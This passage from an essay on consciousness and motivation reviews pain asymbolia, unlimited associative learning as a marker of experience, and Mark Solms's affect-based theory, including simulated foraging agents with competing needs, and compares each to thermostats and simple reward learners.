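In pain asymbolia, a person recognizes pain but doesn't mind it. Marcelo Berthier and colleagues (1988) described six such patients in *Asymbolia for Pain*. All six had brain damage that included the insula, a region folded beneath the brain's surface. The patients could tell a sharp stimulus from a dull one, but they didn't pull away normally from painful stimuli, and some smiled or laughed during the tests.

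Cochrane thinks these patients register damage to the body without the unpleasantness that normally accompanies it. He also notes that they keep some protective reflexes. Klein argues instead that the patients no longer care about their bodies the way other people do, so a pain that would alarm someone else doesn't concern them. This better explains another of Berthier's findings, that the patients were also unmoved by threatening gestures. If they lacked only the unpleasantness of pain, a fist coming toward the face should still have frightened them.

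On either explanation, a patient is aware of something that would normally motivate her strongly, but it has little effect on her. Her other motives can be intact, so she may still get hungry, enjoy visits and want to go home.

### Removing one piece at a time

Experiments may show that any particular influence on behavior can be unconscious without showing that all of them could be unconscious at once. Similarly, a two-engine airplane that can fly with either engine off may not be able to fly with both off. Pessiglione's volunteers were awake, had understood the instructions and knew that squeezing could earn them money. They were unaware only of how much a particular squeeze was worth. The thirsty students had the pitcher in front of them, and nobody in either experiment pursued an option without knowing about it.

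The idea that motivation is choice among noticed options is still partly defensible, because a person can be aware of an option but unaware of something that makes it more attractive. Janet Taylor and Ian McCloskey (1996) went further in *Selection of Motor Responses on the Basis of Unperceived Stimuli*, where a light that participants couldn't see determined which of two movements they made. But the participants had already prepared both movements, as the experimenters had instructed.

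A larger part of consciousness is missing during sleep. In *Consciousness as a Decision to Engage*, the neuroscientists Shadlen and Kiani (2011) propose that waking up results from an unconscious decision to engage with the world. They note that a mother who badly needs sleep may wake when her baby cries but not when a tornado alarm sounds. Her sleeping brain must be giving the cry more weight, and a weight that determines which action is taken is motivation in the broad sense. This is probably the best example of a motive operating in someone unaware of her surroundings. However, she may have been dreaming, and she cares about the baby because of what has happened while she was awake.

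The evidence for awareness without motivation has a similar gap. Patients with severe apathy still answer questions and follow instructions, so they have some motivation left. L pulled up her covers, which suggests that she had at least one small motive if she was conscious. If she was not conscious, she isn't an example of awareness without motivation. Someone who was fully aware but had no motives would have no motive to tell anyone. Researchers could detect her awareness only from a brain scan or from what she remembered after recovering, and a scan that required her to follow instructions would miss it.

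All of these people are conscious, although some have lost one part of their minds and others never became aware of one influence on them. Nobody has shown that the controller that weighs heating against drying was ever conscious of anything. If it has motives, they are not like the effect of a hidden coin on someone who already wants money.

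## Whether learning new goals marks the start of experience

One way to find out what consciousness requires is to ask what changed when it first evolved. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose in *Experiencing* (2010) that experience began when animals became able to learn by association, because this kind of learning gave them new goals.

A thermostat can't learn to pursue anything new. Suppose cold air rushes into a house a few seconds after each rumble of the garage door. Even after a thousand rumbles, the thermostat turns on the heat only once the cold has reached its sensor. A dog that sleeps in the hall would soon learn to get up at the sound and find its blanket.

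### Fighting for ends

Ginsburg and Jablonka start from an example by the psychologist William James. An animal that meets a bear for the first time runs away by reflex. James thought fear is the feeling of the body's response, such as the running and the pounding heart, so it comes after the flight has begun. Ginsburg and Jablonka add memory. At a later meeting, the sight of a bear also reactivates traces of the earlier bear, the escape route and the shelter it led to. The animal can then feel afraid before it moves, and the fear steers it toward the shelter.

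Ginsburg and Jablonka's simpler case is a crab that has not yet learned what food is. A shortage of nutrients makes it move about, but it has nothing specific to look for. Once it has learned that certain things end the shortage, it can search for them and learn that a certain vibration in the water tends to accompany them. When the crab is next hungry, its nervous system combines the signals of shortage with traces of what has relieved it before. Ginsburg and Jablonka call this combination a "categorizing sensory state". The traces connected with shortage dominate at first. As the crab detects and follows a smell, the traces connected with being full become more active, and they dominate once it has eaten.

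Ginsburg and Jablonka think that these states are experiences and that they also drive the animal. Wanting is what the crab experiences as it goes from hungry to full. On this account, consciousness and motivation appear together in evolution, which is how Ginsburg and Jablonka interpret James's remark that every consciousness seems to itself to be "a fighter for ends".

Animals also learn to pursue things that meet no need, whereas the crab may have learned only new ways to meet an old one. A rat that has often heard a click just before food arrives will learn to press a new lever that produces only the click. To do something similar, a thermostat would have to start bringing about something other than 20 °C.

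It is less clear that consciousness and motivation appear together on this account. A jellyfish has no brain, but when it is short of food, its nerves show a persistent pattern of activity that differs from their activity at other times. Ginsburg and Jablonka call such patterns "limited experiencing" and say that they had no function until associative learning evolved. If limited experiencing is a faint kind of feeling, then experience came before motivation, and learning only gave it a function. If it isn't a feeling, then something about learning must turn a sensory state into a felt one, and Ginsburg and Jablonka say they can't identify what does this.

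Research on jellyfish has since raised another difficulty for the idea that associative learning marks the start of experience. In 2010, Ginsburg and Jablonka reported that nobody had found definite associative learning in jellyfish or their relatives, and they thought it plausible that such learning needs a brain. In *Associative Learning in the Box Jellyfish Tripedalia cystophora* (2023), Jan Bielecki and colleagues put jellyfish in a round tank with faint gray bars on its wall, which look like distant mangrove roots. The jellyfish kept bumping into the wall at first, but after seven and a half minutes they hit it about half as often and made about four times as many successful turns away from it. Either these jellyfish have experiences or simple association isn't enough for experience. By 2023, Ginsburg and Jablonka had adopted a stricter criterion.

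### Unlimited associative learning

*The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) defines and defends the stricter criterion, unlimited associative learning. It is called "unlimited" because an animal could never form all the associations open to it in one lifetime. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) lists five features that distinguish it from more limited kinds. These features can be compared with those of a simple reward learner, a program that stores an estimate of the reward that will follow each signal on a list. After each signal, the program moves its estimate halfway toward the reward that actually comes. If a signal always precedes a reward of 1, its estimate goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

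An animal with unlimited associative learning can learn about a *compound*, a pattern of features taken together. Honeybees can learn that each of two odors alone means sugar but that the mixture doesn't. The simple reward learner can't learn this if it adds up the numbers for the signals present. It needs a 1 for each odor, so the mixture gets 2 when it should get 0. A programmer could add a separate number for the mixture, but 20 features have more than a million possible combinations.

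The animal can also learn about something *novel*, which triggers no reflex and has no earlier connection with reward or harm. In one type of experiment, a fruit fly hangs from a thin wire inside a drum with patterns on its wall, and turns the drum by trying to turn itself. Flies avoid dangerous heat without training. If a beam of heat comes on whenever the fly faces one of the patterns, the fly also learns to avoid that pattern.

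In *second-order conditioning*, one learned signal gives value to another. Honeybees that have learned that an odor means sugar can then learn about a second odor that comes just before the first, even when no sugar follows. The simple reward learner can't do this, because the second odor's number stays at 0 when no reward follows. But if the program treats the first odor's number as a reward, a single pairing raises the second odor's number from 0 to about 0.44. Repeating the process produces chains of signals.

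In *trace conditioning*, an animal learns to link two events separated by a gap in time. For example, a rabbit can learn to blink at a tone that stops before a puff of air hits its eye. Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, impairs this learning in rabbits, rats and humans. To do the same, the reward learner would need a record of recent signals.

The last feature is that *values can change quickly*. In an experiment by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981), rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then took some of the rats away from the lever and made them ill after they ate that food. Back at the lever, these rats pressed it less than the others, although it delivered no food during the test and so gave them no new information. The simple reward learner would still have a value of 0.875 for the lever until it pressed the lever and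 got a bad result.

The table also includes a self-tuning thermostat, which measures how long the house takes to warm up. If warming up took 80 minutes yesterday, the thermostat turns on the heat at 5:40 today so that the house is warm at 7:00.

| Feature | Basic thermostat | Self-tuning thermostat | Simple reward learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds | No | No | No, it adds up separate values |
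| Novel signals | No | No, it learns only about warming times | Only signals on its list |
| Second-order conditioning | No | No | Only with an extra rule |
| Learning across a gap | No | No, though it learns how long heating takes to work | Only with a record of recent signals |
| Quick changes of value | No, a person turns the dial | No, a person turns the dial | No, it has to try the action again |

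The self-tuning thermostat gets better at reaching 20 °C by 7:00 but can't learn a new goal. The reward learner comes closer to the kind of learning Ginsburg and Jablonka describe, since a signal that once had no effect on its behavior can become one it acts to obtain.

As far as Birch and colleagues know, nobody has tested any animal for all these abilities at once. Researchers have found compound learning, second-order conditioning and trace conditioning separately in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish. Ginsburg and Jablonka infer from such evidence that most vertebrates, some arthropods such as bees and flies, and octopuses and their close relatives have all of them. They tentatively exclude sea slugs and roundworms.

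### Learning without awareness

If unlimited associative learning requires experience, people shouldn't be able to learn this way about a stimulus they don't experience. Birch and colleagues predict that people will fail at it when another image masks the stimulus, and that people with blindsight will fail when the stimulus is in their blind area. Simpler learning might still be possible in both cases.

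The best-known evidence for the link comes from Robert Clark and Larry Squire's *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems* (1998). Volunteers watched a silent film while sounds played and puffs of air hit one eye. In the delay version, the sound that predicted the puff continued until the puff and ended with it. In the trace version, a gap of 500 or 1,000 milliseconds separated the two. Afterwards, Clark and Squire tested whether the volunteers had noticed how the sounds and puffs were related. In the delay version, volunteers who hadn't noticed learned to blink at the right sound as well as those who had, but in the trace version, only those who had noticed learned.

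However, the volunteers who failed to learn presumably heard the sounds and felt the puffs, but they did not know that one predicted the other. The experiment suggests that trace conditioning in people depends on being able to say how two events are related, which is a more sophisticated ability than experiencing them. If people need this knowledge for trace conditioning, a rabbit that succeeds at it must either have such knowledge or learn in some other way.

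Sleeping people can also pass a version of the test. In *Humans Can Learn New Information during Sleep* (2012), Anat Arzi and colleagues played tones to sleeping people and followed them with pleasant or unpleasant smells. People sniff pleasant smells more deeply, even when asleep. The sleepers came to sniff more deeply at the tones that had preceded pleasant smells, even when no smell followed. They still did so after waking up, though they didn't remember learning anything. Either this kind of learning, called trace conditioning, doesn't need awareness, or the sleepers were aware of more than they could remember.

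In *The diagnostic and prognostic value of auditory statistical learning ability*, researchers played patients with severe brain injuries a stream of four syllables per second that contained repeated made-up words. In minimally conscious patients, brain activity gradually began to follow the rhythm of the words. In patients who showed no signs of awareness, it followed only the syllables. This fits the idea that more complex learning needs consciousness, but more severe brain damage could have removed both the learning and the consciousness. The brain scans described earlier also showed that some patients who seem unaware at the bedside are conscious.

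People can apparently learn something about images they aren't aware of seeing. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019), a review of a book by Ginsburg and Jablonka, describes an experiment in which people saw a picture too briefly to be aware of it and then got an electric shock. Eventually their skin reacted as soon as the picture appeared. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) reported that people came to favor hidden symbols that won them money over ones that lost it. But in *Evidence That Instrumental Conditioning Requires Conscious Awareness in Humans*, Lina Skora and colleagues (2021) found no such learning when they checked more carefully that people were unaware of the symbols.

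Rats can learn from punishment without using their brains. James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats in the upper back and then gave one hind leg a shock whenever it hung too low. Within half an hour, the rats were keeping the leg up. Other rats received shocks at the same moments, whatever their own legs were doing, and did not learn to keep them up. Adrian Horridge had obtained a similar result with headless cockroaches in 1962. These findings are a problem for the view that a new goal is a sign of experience, because the rats' spinal cords acquired something very like a new set point even though no signals from the leg could reach the brain.

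The findings also bear on whether reward and punishment work through feelings. In *Consciousness as an adaptation*, Slurink quotes the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who thought that rewards and punishments probably work so well because they produce feelings. Slurink criticizes Daniel Dennett for claiming that learning from reward doesn't imply sentience. Grau's results in rats support Dennett's claim, at least for simple learning, and so does the reward learner, which needs only arithmetic. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims that plants are conscious, treats simple association as possible without consciousness but advanced learning about rewards and punishments as a sign of feelings.

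None of this refutes the stricter criterion. The shocks in the spinal experiments were simple, and rats needed no training to react to them. The wallaby was a new and compound stimulus, but the experiment did not include second-order conditioning. Birch knows of no demonstration that second-order conditioning of any kind works in people who are unaware of the stimuli. He also knows of nobody who has looked for it and failed to find it, and he considers the evidence "inconclusive".

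The results do weaken the case that insects have experiences. If people can learn about a hidden wallaby, then a bee's learning about a new compound is not enough to show that it does. Bees can also do second-order conditioning with odors, but nobody has tested whether they can do it with new compounds. They might use separate mechanisms for sight and smell, neither of which amounts to unlimited associative learning.

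### Fear that holds an animal back

Ginsburg and Jablonka hold that a conscious state drives a hungry animal toward food. In *The function(s) of consciousness* (2024), Lacalli agrees with them that consciousness evolved with learning and memory, but suggests that it may have begun by stopping an animal from going after food when it was dangerous.

Suppose an early mammal smells food and sets off toward it, perhaps without any consciousness. On the way it smells an odor that was present when it was once attacked. The odor activates the memory of the attack, the memory produces a feeling of fear, and the fear slows the animal or turns it aside. Because this takes time, the feeling changes an action already under way rather than starting one. If the fear returns often enough in the same place, the animal's internal map of its territory comes to mark that place as dangerous, and the animal can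 plan a safer route.

Lacalli thinks that simple conditioning without stored memories would only replace one automatic reaction with another, and would not give an animal control over its own behavior. An animal that can recall what happened last time can interrupt an evolved sequence of behavior at once, rather than after many generations of natural selection.

An engineer could build a furnace that records the conditions in which it overheats and runs at lower power when they recur. Its past would then limit its output, but, as with the heater alarm described earlier, we would have no reason to think it felt anything. Lacalli accepts that unconscious mechanisms might do the job equally well, and that it takes "something of a leap of faith" to suppose that consciousness does it better. He suggests that conscious feelings may help to label memories for later use, or make recalled ones more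 effective. His proposal plausibly explains how fear could be useful to an animal that already feels it, but not why a memory has to be felt to restrain the animal.

### Marker and mechanism

A marker of experience can indicate that an animal has experiences without producing them. Similarly, cooked bones in an ancient cave are good evidence that someone there had fire, but cooking doesn't produce fire, and people who eat raw food may have fire too.

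Birch and colleagues present unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness. They borrow the idea from research on the origin of life, where the chemist Tibor Gánti and others proposed that unlimited heredity, such as DNA's, indicates life because it requires everything else that living things do. Birch and colleagues list eight capacities, including attention, a way of evaluating things, the integration of information over time and a distinction between self and other. They argue that many researchers would agree that a living organism with all eight has experience, and that unlimited associative learning requires all eight.

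On this view, experience comes from the capacities that make learning possible, whether or not the learning has happened yet. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, say that a newborn baby can feel hunger before it has stored enough memories to show unlimited associative learning. They say this learning marks when consciousness evolved, not when it begins in an individual. This improves on the 2010 paper's prediction that blocking the proteins involved in associative learning would selectively remove consciousness, since people can be conscious of things they don't later remember, as highway hypnosis suggested.

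Unlimited associative learning is a positive marker, so its presence can support the claim that a bee has experiences, but its absence doesn't show that a thermostat has none. In *The learning-consciousness connection*, a reply to nine commentaries, the same three writers decline to add a marker that would rule out consciousness, even in plants. Someone who agrees with Chalmers that a thermostat might have very simple experience can accept everything the writers say about animals.

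Others doubt that even the presence of the marker indicates experience. According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey would say that it shows only that an animal uses information intelligently, and that felt experience came later, in some birds and mammals. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* points out that the hippocampus, perhaps the clearest example of an adaptation for flexible learning, could do much of its work unconsciously. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply to Humphrey that unlimited associative learning already includes the sense of self that he considers essential. Their reply is persuasive if a sense of self means telling one's own movements from other events, but less so if it means a feeling of being someone, because they would then be assuming that the learner has experiences.

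### A machine that meets the criterion

A programmer could improve the simple reward learner until it had all five features. It would need a network that responded to combinations of signals, a record of recent signals, the rule by which one signal gains value from another, and a model of which action leads to which result. In *When Will Robots Be Sentient?* (2021), Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka say that a major obstacle to conscious robots is the failure to build a machine that can learn about anything. This might suggest that such a machine would be conscious.

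The 2020 paper is more cautious. It accepts that people might build a machine with unlimited associative learning but few of the eight capacities, and denies that this would be a counterexample, because such a machine would exist only if conscious animals had evolved and designed it. Similarly, a microwave oven can cook meat without fire, but this doesn't weaken cooked bones in an ancient cave as evidence of fire, since nobody could have made a microwave oven in a world that had never had fire.

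This is a fair defense of the marker in animals, but it implies that a machine's success is very weak evidence of experience. A program written to pass five learning tests is no more evidence of experience than chalk drawn on a cave wall to look like soot is evidence of fire. Examining the machine directly for the eight capacities wouldn't settle the question either, because Birch and colleagues claim only that the eight are enough in living organisms. If a robot had all eight, it would still be unclear whether it matters that the robot isn't alive.

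## Whether a felt need is what makes choice possible

Learning helps an animal only because some outcomes are better for it than others. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, thinks consciousness began with this difference between outcomes, as a feeling of how well or badly an animal was meeting its needs. He starts from affect, meaning hunger, pain, suffocation and other states that are good or bad for whoever is in them, whereas many scientists start from vision and ask why seeing red involves an experience. He argues that affect is the basic form of consciousness, and that perception and thought become conscious only when they serve it.

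If he is right, the felt need comes before choice and enables an animal to choose when neither instinct nor habit determines what it does. The idea that motivation is choice among noticed options would then have the order wrong.

### From regulation to feeling

Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, describes affect as an extended form of homeostasis. The extension matters because he says he does not believe that thermostats are conscious, or that homeostasis always involves feeling in people. The body regulates blood pressure without any feeling, which is why someone can have dangerously high blood pressure for years and not know it.

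Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, explain what the extension adds by describing animals trapped in a burning building. Breathing normally keeps an animal's blood gases in balance automatically. In the fire, the air contains too much carbon dioxide and too little oxygen, so ordinary breathing stops working. The animals have no inborn response that fits, and they start to behave more randomly. A few happen to do the right thing and survive. Natural selection might turn what the survivors did into an instinct over many generations, but that wouldn't help the animals that died.

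An animal that could feel itself suffocating would have a better chance of surviving. If the feeling grew worse as the animal ran toward the stairs and eased as it neared a broken window, the animal could change direction in time, and it might remember the window afterwards. Solms and his colleagues think that feeling evolved so that an individual can tell how its attempts are going while it can still try something else.

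Telling better from worse can't be enough for feeling, though. As the bacterium *E. coli* swims, it compares the chemicals around it with those of a few seconds ago. It keeps going if conditions are improving and turns in a random direction if they are getting worse. The animals in the smoke need to do much the same thing, and Solms does not claim that every living thing is conscious. He therefore needs the next step in his account, in which an animal with many needs gives priority to one of them.

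Someone at a long lecture may not feel her full bladder until the lecture ends and she can relieve it, unless the need becomes acute sooner. Solms and colleagues use this example to show that which need a person feels depends on her other needs and her opportunities. Her body regulates the rest automatically. The felt need then guides voluntary action, which is also how she learns. Once she has a reliable way to deal with a situation, she can do it by habit, and Solms thinks the feeling fades because it is no longer needed.

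### Evidence from the brain stem

Solms's case that affect comes first depends heavily on evidence about the brain stem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Very small injuries in part of it can cause a coma, but animals that have lost their entire cortex, like the cats described earlier, still move about purposefully.

Some children are born with almost no cortex. Solms quotes the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, who spent a week with five families of such children. The children smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and arched their backs and cried when they weren't. They preferred certain toys and tunes, and some could work a switch to start a favorite toy. Solms concludes that it surely feels like something to be one of these children.

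Other neuroscientists accept that the brain stem is necessary for consciousness but think it only switches the cortex on, as a power supply does for a radio. Solms replies that stimulating the brain stem and the regions connected to it produces particular feelings, not just more wakefulness. In *ActInf GuestStream 16 Mark Solms*, the record of a 2022 talk, he includes stimulation of the substantia nigra among his main evidence. In one case, a patient suddenly became severely depressed when surgeons turned on the current.

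This is good evidence that the brain stem helps determine what people feel, but it is less clear that it can produce feelings alone. The patients who described their feelings had a cortex, which the stimulation could also have affected, and the children without a cortex couldn't describe anything. Their laughter is still evidence of pleasure, just as a cat's reactions are evidence of pain, because children and cats are similar to people who can report their feelings. Someone can accept this about children and cats without concluding anything about machines.

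### Eight-tenths of two different things

Solms and colleagues argue that needs feel different from each other because they cannot simply be added together. Suppose an animal in the burning building is at 8/10 of overheating and 8/10 of suffocation, for a "total need" of 16/20. It could lower this total by escaping the heat without finding any air. If it moved to a cooler room full of smoke, overheating might fall to 2 while suffocation rose to 10. The animal would die even though its total had dropped from 16 to 12.

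Some researchers conclude that an animal has to treat its needs as different categories, as different as weight and height. They suggest that these categories may be the evolutionary basis of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Suffocation would feel different from overheating because no amount of cooling makes up for a lack of air.

The arithmetic is a good argument against adding needs together, but it doesn't rule out using a single number to choose between actions. Solms and colleagues say in a note that an animal must eventually do this. The animal must still keep its needs separate until that point and satisfy each one. The formula for drive given earlier also measures each deficit separately before combining them.

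Keeping quantities separate doesn't require feeling them. A car's dashboard has separate gauges for fuel and engine temperature because a full tank can't make up for an overheating engine, but nobody concludes from this that the car feels two kinds of discomfort. A spreadsheet can likewise keep weight and height in different columns.

Solms allows that a very complicated set of unfelt rules could in principle rank an animal's needs in every situation that evolution could predict, but he thinks feeling becomes necessary when the animal can't predict what its choices will lead to. This moves the argument from the number of needs to the novelty of the situation. Yet the imaginary animal that had never seen a melon also chose well, by estimating what the melon would do for its hunger and thirst. Even if its estimates had been vague or wrong, it could have corrected them after a few bites, still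 using only arithmetic.

### Feeling as a change of gain

Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, make the stronger claim that they can specify conditions sufficient for attributing feeling. Friston, a neuroscientist, is known for the free energy principle, which describes living things as staying within the states they need by reducing a quantity called free energy. Roughly, free energy is high when a system's model of the world and its own body predicts its sensations badly.

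Solms's 2019 equations show what this involves. The system has a prediction error, e, which is the difference between what it senses and what it predicted. It multiplies the error by a precision, ω, which represents how far it trusts that error, and it acts in proportion to the result. Precision therefore has the same role as the 200 W per degree in the heater described earlier, except that it can change. For a single signal, it changes at the rate

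½ × (1/ω − e²),

so it stops changing when ω = 1/e². If the error is usually about 0.5, the precision settles at 4. If the error is usually about 2, it settles at 0.25. Solms identifies affect with the adjustment of precision.

A thermostat could do this calculation. Suppose it has one sensor in the hall, which is usually within half a degree of what the device predicts, and another by the fireplace, which is usually about two degrees off. The device would give the hall sensor a weight of 4 and the other a weight of 0.25. If they read 18 °C and 22 °C, it would estimate the temperature as

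(4 × 18 + 0.25 × 22) / 4.25 ≈ 18.2 °C.

If someone moved an armchair in front of the hall sensor and its readings became erratic, the thermostat would gradually weight them less. Engineers often combine sensors in roughly this way, and doing so is unlikely to give a thermostat feelings.

Solms would presumably reply that the adjustment is felt only in a system that must rank several needs in unfamiliar situations. He also says that a machine's precisions could be set so that all its responses were automatic. But the equation includes none of these conditions, so it describes one thing that feelings might do for an animal without settling whether other systems that do the same thing have feelings.

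### An agent with three needs

Solms's group is trying to build a system that meets the other conditions too. Their artificial agent lives in a simple virtual world, where it survives only if it meets three competing needs. It has no direct access to that world or to its own simulated body. At each step it receives a limited set of signals and sends back one action. These signals and actions form a boundary that statisticians call a Markov blanket, meaning that the inside and the outside affect each other only through it. The agent therefore has to infer both how hungry it is and where the food is, and it can be wrong about either.

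An active inference agent chooses between plans by their expected free energy. A plan scores well if it is likely to bring the agent to a state it prefers, such as having eaten, or to reduce the agent's uncertainty. If water is equally likely to be in either of two places, a detour to a spot where the agent can see which place has it would be worth one bit of information, even though there is nothing to drink at that spot.

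*Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version of this architecture, an agent that searches a 10-by-10 grid for resources that shift with the seasons. Before it acts, the agent simulates several sequences of moves. At each simulated move, it works out what it would observe and how that would change its model of the world, then uses the changed model to simulate the next move. In early trials, when it still had the most to learn, the agent survived 8.2% longer on average than a version that didn't simulate its own learning, and 35% longer than a reinforcement learner that also tracked its uncertainty.

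*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a related agent with hunger, thirst and suffocation. The agent moves on a 6-by-6 grid with two food squares and two water squares. Its stores of food and water each start at 5 and fall by 1 at each step, and it dies if either reaches 0. Suffocation increases while the agent is on a water square and decreases elsewhere. It discourages the agent from staying in the water but can't kill it.

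The signals from the agent's body are often wrong. In one version of the agent, each signal was right 65% of the time. Another version had the same total reliability but concentrated it on whichever need the agent inferred to be most urgent. The signal for that need was right 90% of the time and the others about 57%. Suppose the agent thinks that its food store is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the hunger signal reads 1. If the agent knows how reliable the signal is, it will be 98% sure that the store is 1 when it is attending to hunger, and 87% sure when it isn't.

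In 35,200 trials per agent, the agent that attended to its most urgent need survived for 60 steps 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the agent that treated its signals equally. A third version attended to its *least* urgent need and did worse than either. The task was hard, since even a planner with an exact model of how the world worked survived only about 66% of the time.

These results support Solms's view that a system with several needs benefits from giving one of them priority. Grimbly and colleagues didn't test whether the priority has to be felt, and they use "attention" in a narrow technical sense that doesn't imply feeling. They also turned off the part of the score that rewards an agent for seeking information, so the difference in survival didn't come from a drive to reduce uncertainty.

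This agent's way of ranking needs poses a difficulty for the argument about the burning building. The agent converts each store to a need between 0 and 1 by subtracting the store from 5 and dividing by 5. A food store of 1 gives a need of 0.8, and a level of 1 on the suffocation scale gives the same need. If the estimated needs are equal, the agent attends to whichever comes first in a list. It treats 8/10 of one need as equally urgent to 8/10 of another, though it doesn't add them together, and this was good enough to double its chance of survival.

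In another experiment, closer to the situations where feeling is supposed to be most useful, Grimbly and colleagues made food turn to poison at random as the agent moved onto it. When the chance was 2% at each visit, the agent that attended to its most urgent need survived in 56% of trials and the other agent in 22%. At 10%, they survived in 8% and 4% respectively. Attending to the most urgent need still helped, but it saved far fewer agents when food was more likely to turn to poison.

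### Returning to a place that does no good

At a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, researchers voted informally on which single test gives the most compelling evidence that an agent feels its needs. According to Solms and colleagues, they chose the hedonic place preference test.

In an ordinary place preference test, an animal finds food in one part of its enclosure and later spends more time there. Natural selection can easily explain this without feelings, because it has shaped animals to look for food. In the hedonic version, the animal gets a drug such as cocaine or morphine, which doesn't nourish it. If it still prefers the place where it got the drug, a natural explanation is that it enjoyed the effect. An animal could also learn to associate the drug with a sound instead of a place.

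Zebrafish pass this test. Solms and colleagues cite a 2011 article by Mathur, Lau and Guo that describes the method, and add that researchers have found the preference repeatedly. They also point out that vertebrates have different brain circuits for eating out of hunger and for taste. In people, eating for taste goes with pleasure, which is why someone full from dinner may still want chocolate.

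The evidence is reasonable but has a gap, as some earlier cases show. The cocaine users who couldn't tell a weak dose from salt water still chose the cocaine more often. People can therefore prefer a drug without being able to report any effect, and a fish might do the same. Berridge's experiments suggest that the drug might also make a place attractive without giving any pleasure. Solms and colleagues write that the fish like *or* want the feeling, but the test can't distinguish liking from wanting, or show that there is a feeling at all.

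A very simple program could pass too. The reward learner described in the previous section could keep an estimate for each place instead of each signal. If a programmer added a reward for entering one corner, the program would learn to keep returning there, although the corner did it no good.

Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass this test. If signals that had always meant food appeared in a place without any, the agent would infer that it could reduce its hunger there, give hunger priority, and go. It would keep returning until its real shortage of food became severe enough to outweigh the misleading signals. Neither Solms and colleagues nor Grimbly and colleagues report having run this test.

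Solms and colleagues also concede that passing the test would prove little. An agent without feelings might have a faulty sensor that registered cocaine as food. It would return to the cocaine just as a feeling agent would, and would soon run out of fuel. They therefore base their argument on how the agent produces its behavior, and say that a much simpler situation would be enough. If the agent drifts away from its preferred state and has to infer its condition from uncertain signals, they think it may already be feeling something.

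### What the agent has that a thermostat lacks

A thermostat can make a mistake too. The one near the fireplace, described earlier, might register 22 °C and keep the furnace off while the study is cold.

There are good reasons to say that the agent has a false belief about its hunger in a richer sense than a thermostat has one about the temperature. The agent has learned what its signals usually mean, so two agents with different histories could respond differently to the same signal. Its hunger competes with thirst, which might draw it away from the false food. It also has other signals that can eventually reveal the mistake, whereas the thermostat has only one sensor and nothing to check it against.

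Solms and colleagues call the agent's inferences *subjective* because they can differ from the actual state of its body and depend on the agent's limited point of view. In that sense, the thermostat's reading of 22 °C is subjective too. Solms warned in 2019 that subjectivity and consciousness are not the same thing, and that some philosophers forget this. The agent clearly has a limited point of view, but this doesn't show that it is conscious.

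Solms and colleagues try to close this gap with uncertainty. They say the agent's affect is its changing confidence that it will survive, and that it would feel better as its confidence rose. But they explain in a note that the present agent doesn't represent its own uncertainty. Its beliefs are uncertain in the way that a forecast of 50% rain is uncertain, without including a statement of how uncertain it is. If the agent is meant to learn from its feelings how things are going, it is odd that nothing in it registers this.

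Solms and colleagues offer some evidence that uncertainty and experience occur together in people. When researchers in the early 1950s used optical devices to keep an image fixed on the same part of the retina, the image soon faded. Solms and colleagues take this to show that people stop being conscious of perfectly predictable sensations. The simpler explanation is that cells in the eye stop responding strongly to an image that doesn't move. Pain is harder for them to explain, because someone with a toothache may know exactly which tooth is decaying and when a dentist will remove it, and still feel the pain.

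Their account suggests why choosing feels open. The agent is a computer program that runs the same way whenever it starts from the same conditions, but it can't predict what it will do or how its actions will turn out. If it had complete information about its body, the world and its own processing, it would have nothing left to decide. This plausibly explains why a creature with limited knowledge has to deliberate even if everything it does has a cause. Whether deliberating also involves a *feeling* of freedom depends on whether the creature feels anything.

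### Whether a feeling could go on in the dark

Chalmers doubts that any account of processing can explain experience by itself. In 1995, he asked why the brain's processing of light doesn't go on "in the dark", without any experience. One can also ask why the agent's ranking of its needs doesn't go on without any feeling.

Solms replies that Chalmers chose the wrong example. People can see and remember things unconsciously, so it makes sense to ask why seeing is ever conscious. But an unconscious feeling would be a feeling that nobody felt. Solms thinks it is perverse to ask why feelings don't occur unconsciously, and that explaining how feelings work would therefore explain experience.

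This reply depends on two meanings of "feeling". If a feeling is an experience by definition, it can't be unfelt, but someone has to show that the agent has one. The word can also mean any process that indicates to an animal how it is doing and gives priority to one of its needs. The agent may well have a feeling in that sense, but we can then ask whether it is felt. Solms maintained in his 2022 talk that his claim rests on evidence, not on the meaning of words. Yet Solms and colleagues accept that some affective processes are unconscious, as the experiments with hidden faces would suggest if their results hold up. Once they set those processes aside, the remaining ones are felt by definition.

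Solms and colleagues have a better argument about pleasure and pain. Someone who saw red where everyone else saw green, and the reverse, might behave like other people all her life, but someone who enjoyed burns and found food agonizing would not live long. The quality of a feeling therefore seems to be tied to what it makes us do, in a way that the quality of a color isn't. But Solms and colleagues admit that this shows only what affect must be like if it is conscious. A program that treated every reward as a punishment would fail just as quickly, whether or not it felt anything.

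Thomas Nagel, the philosopher who made "something it is like" the standard way of describing consciousness, gives Solms some support. Solms and colleagues quote a 2023 lecture in which Nagel said that Solms had made a persuasive case for affect as the core of experience. They add that Nagel considers an "affective zombie", a creature with affect but no experience, logically impossible. In the lecture, however, Nagel was discussing where to look for evidence that mind and body are aspects of a single thing, and he thought the most promising place was basic states such as hunger, thirst and bodily pain. He described these states as biologically based, and in the quoted passages he does not discuss whether a simulated agent could have them.

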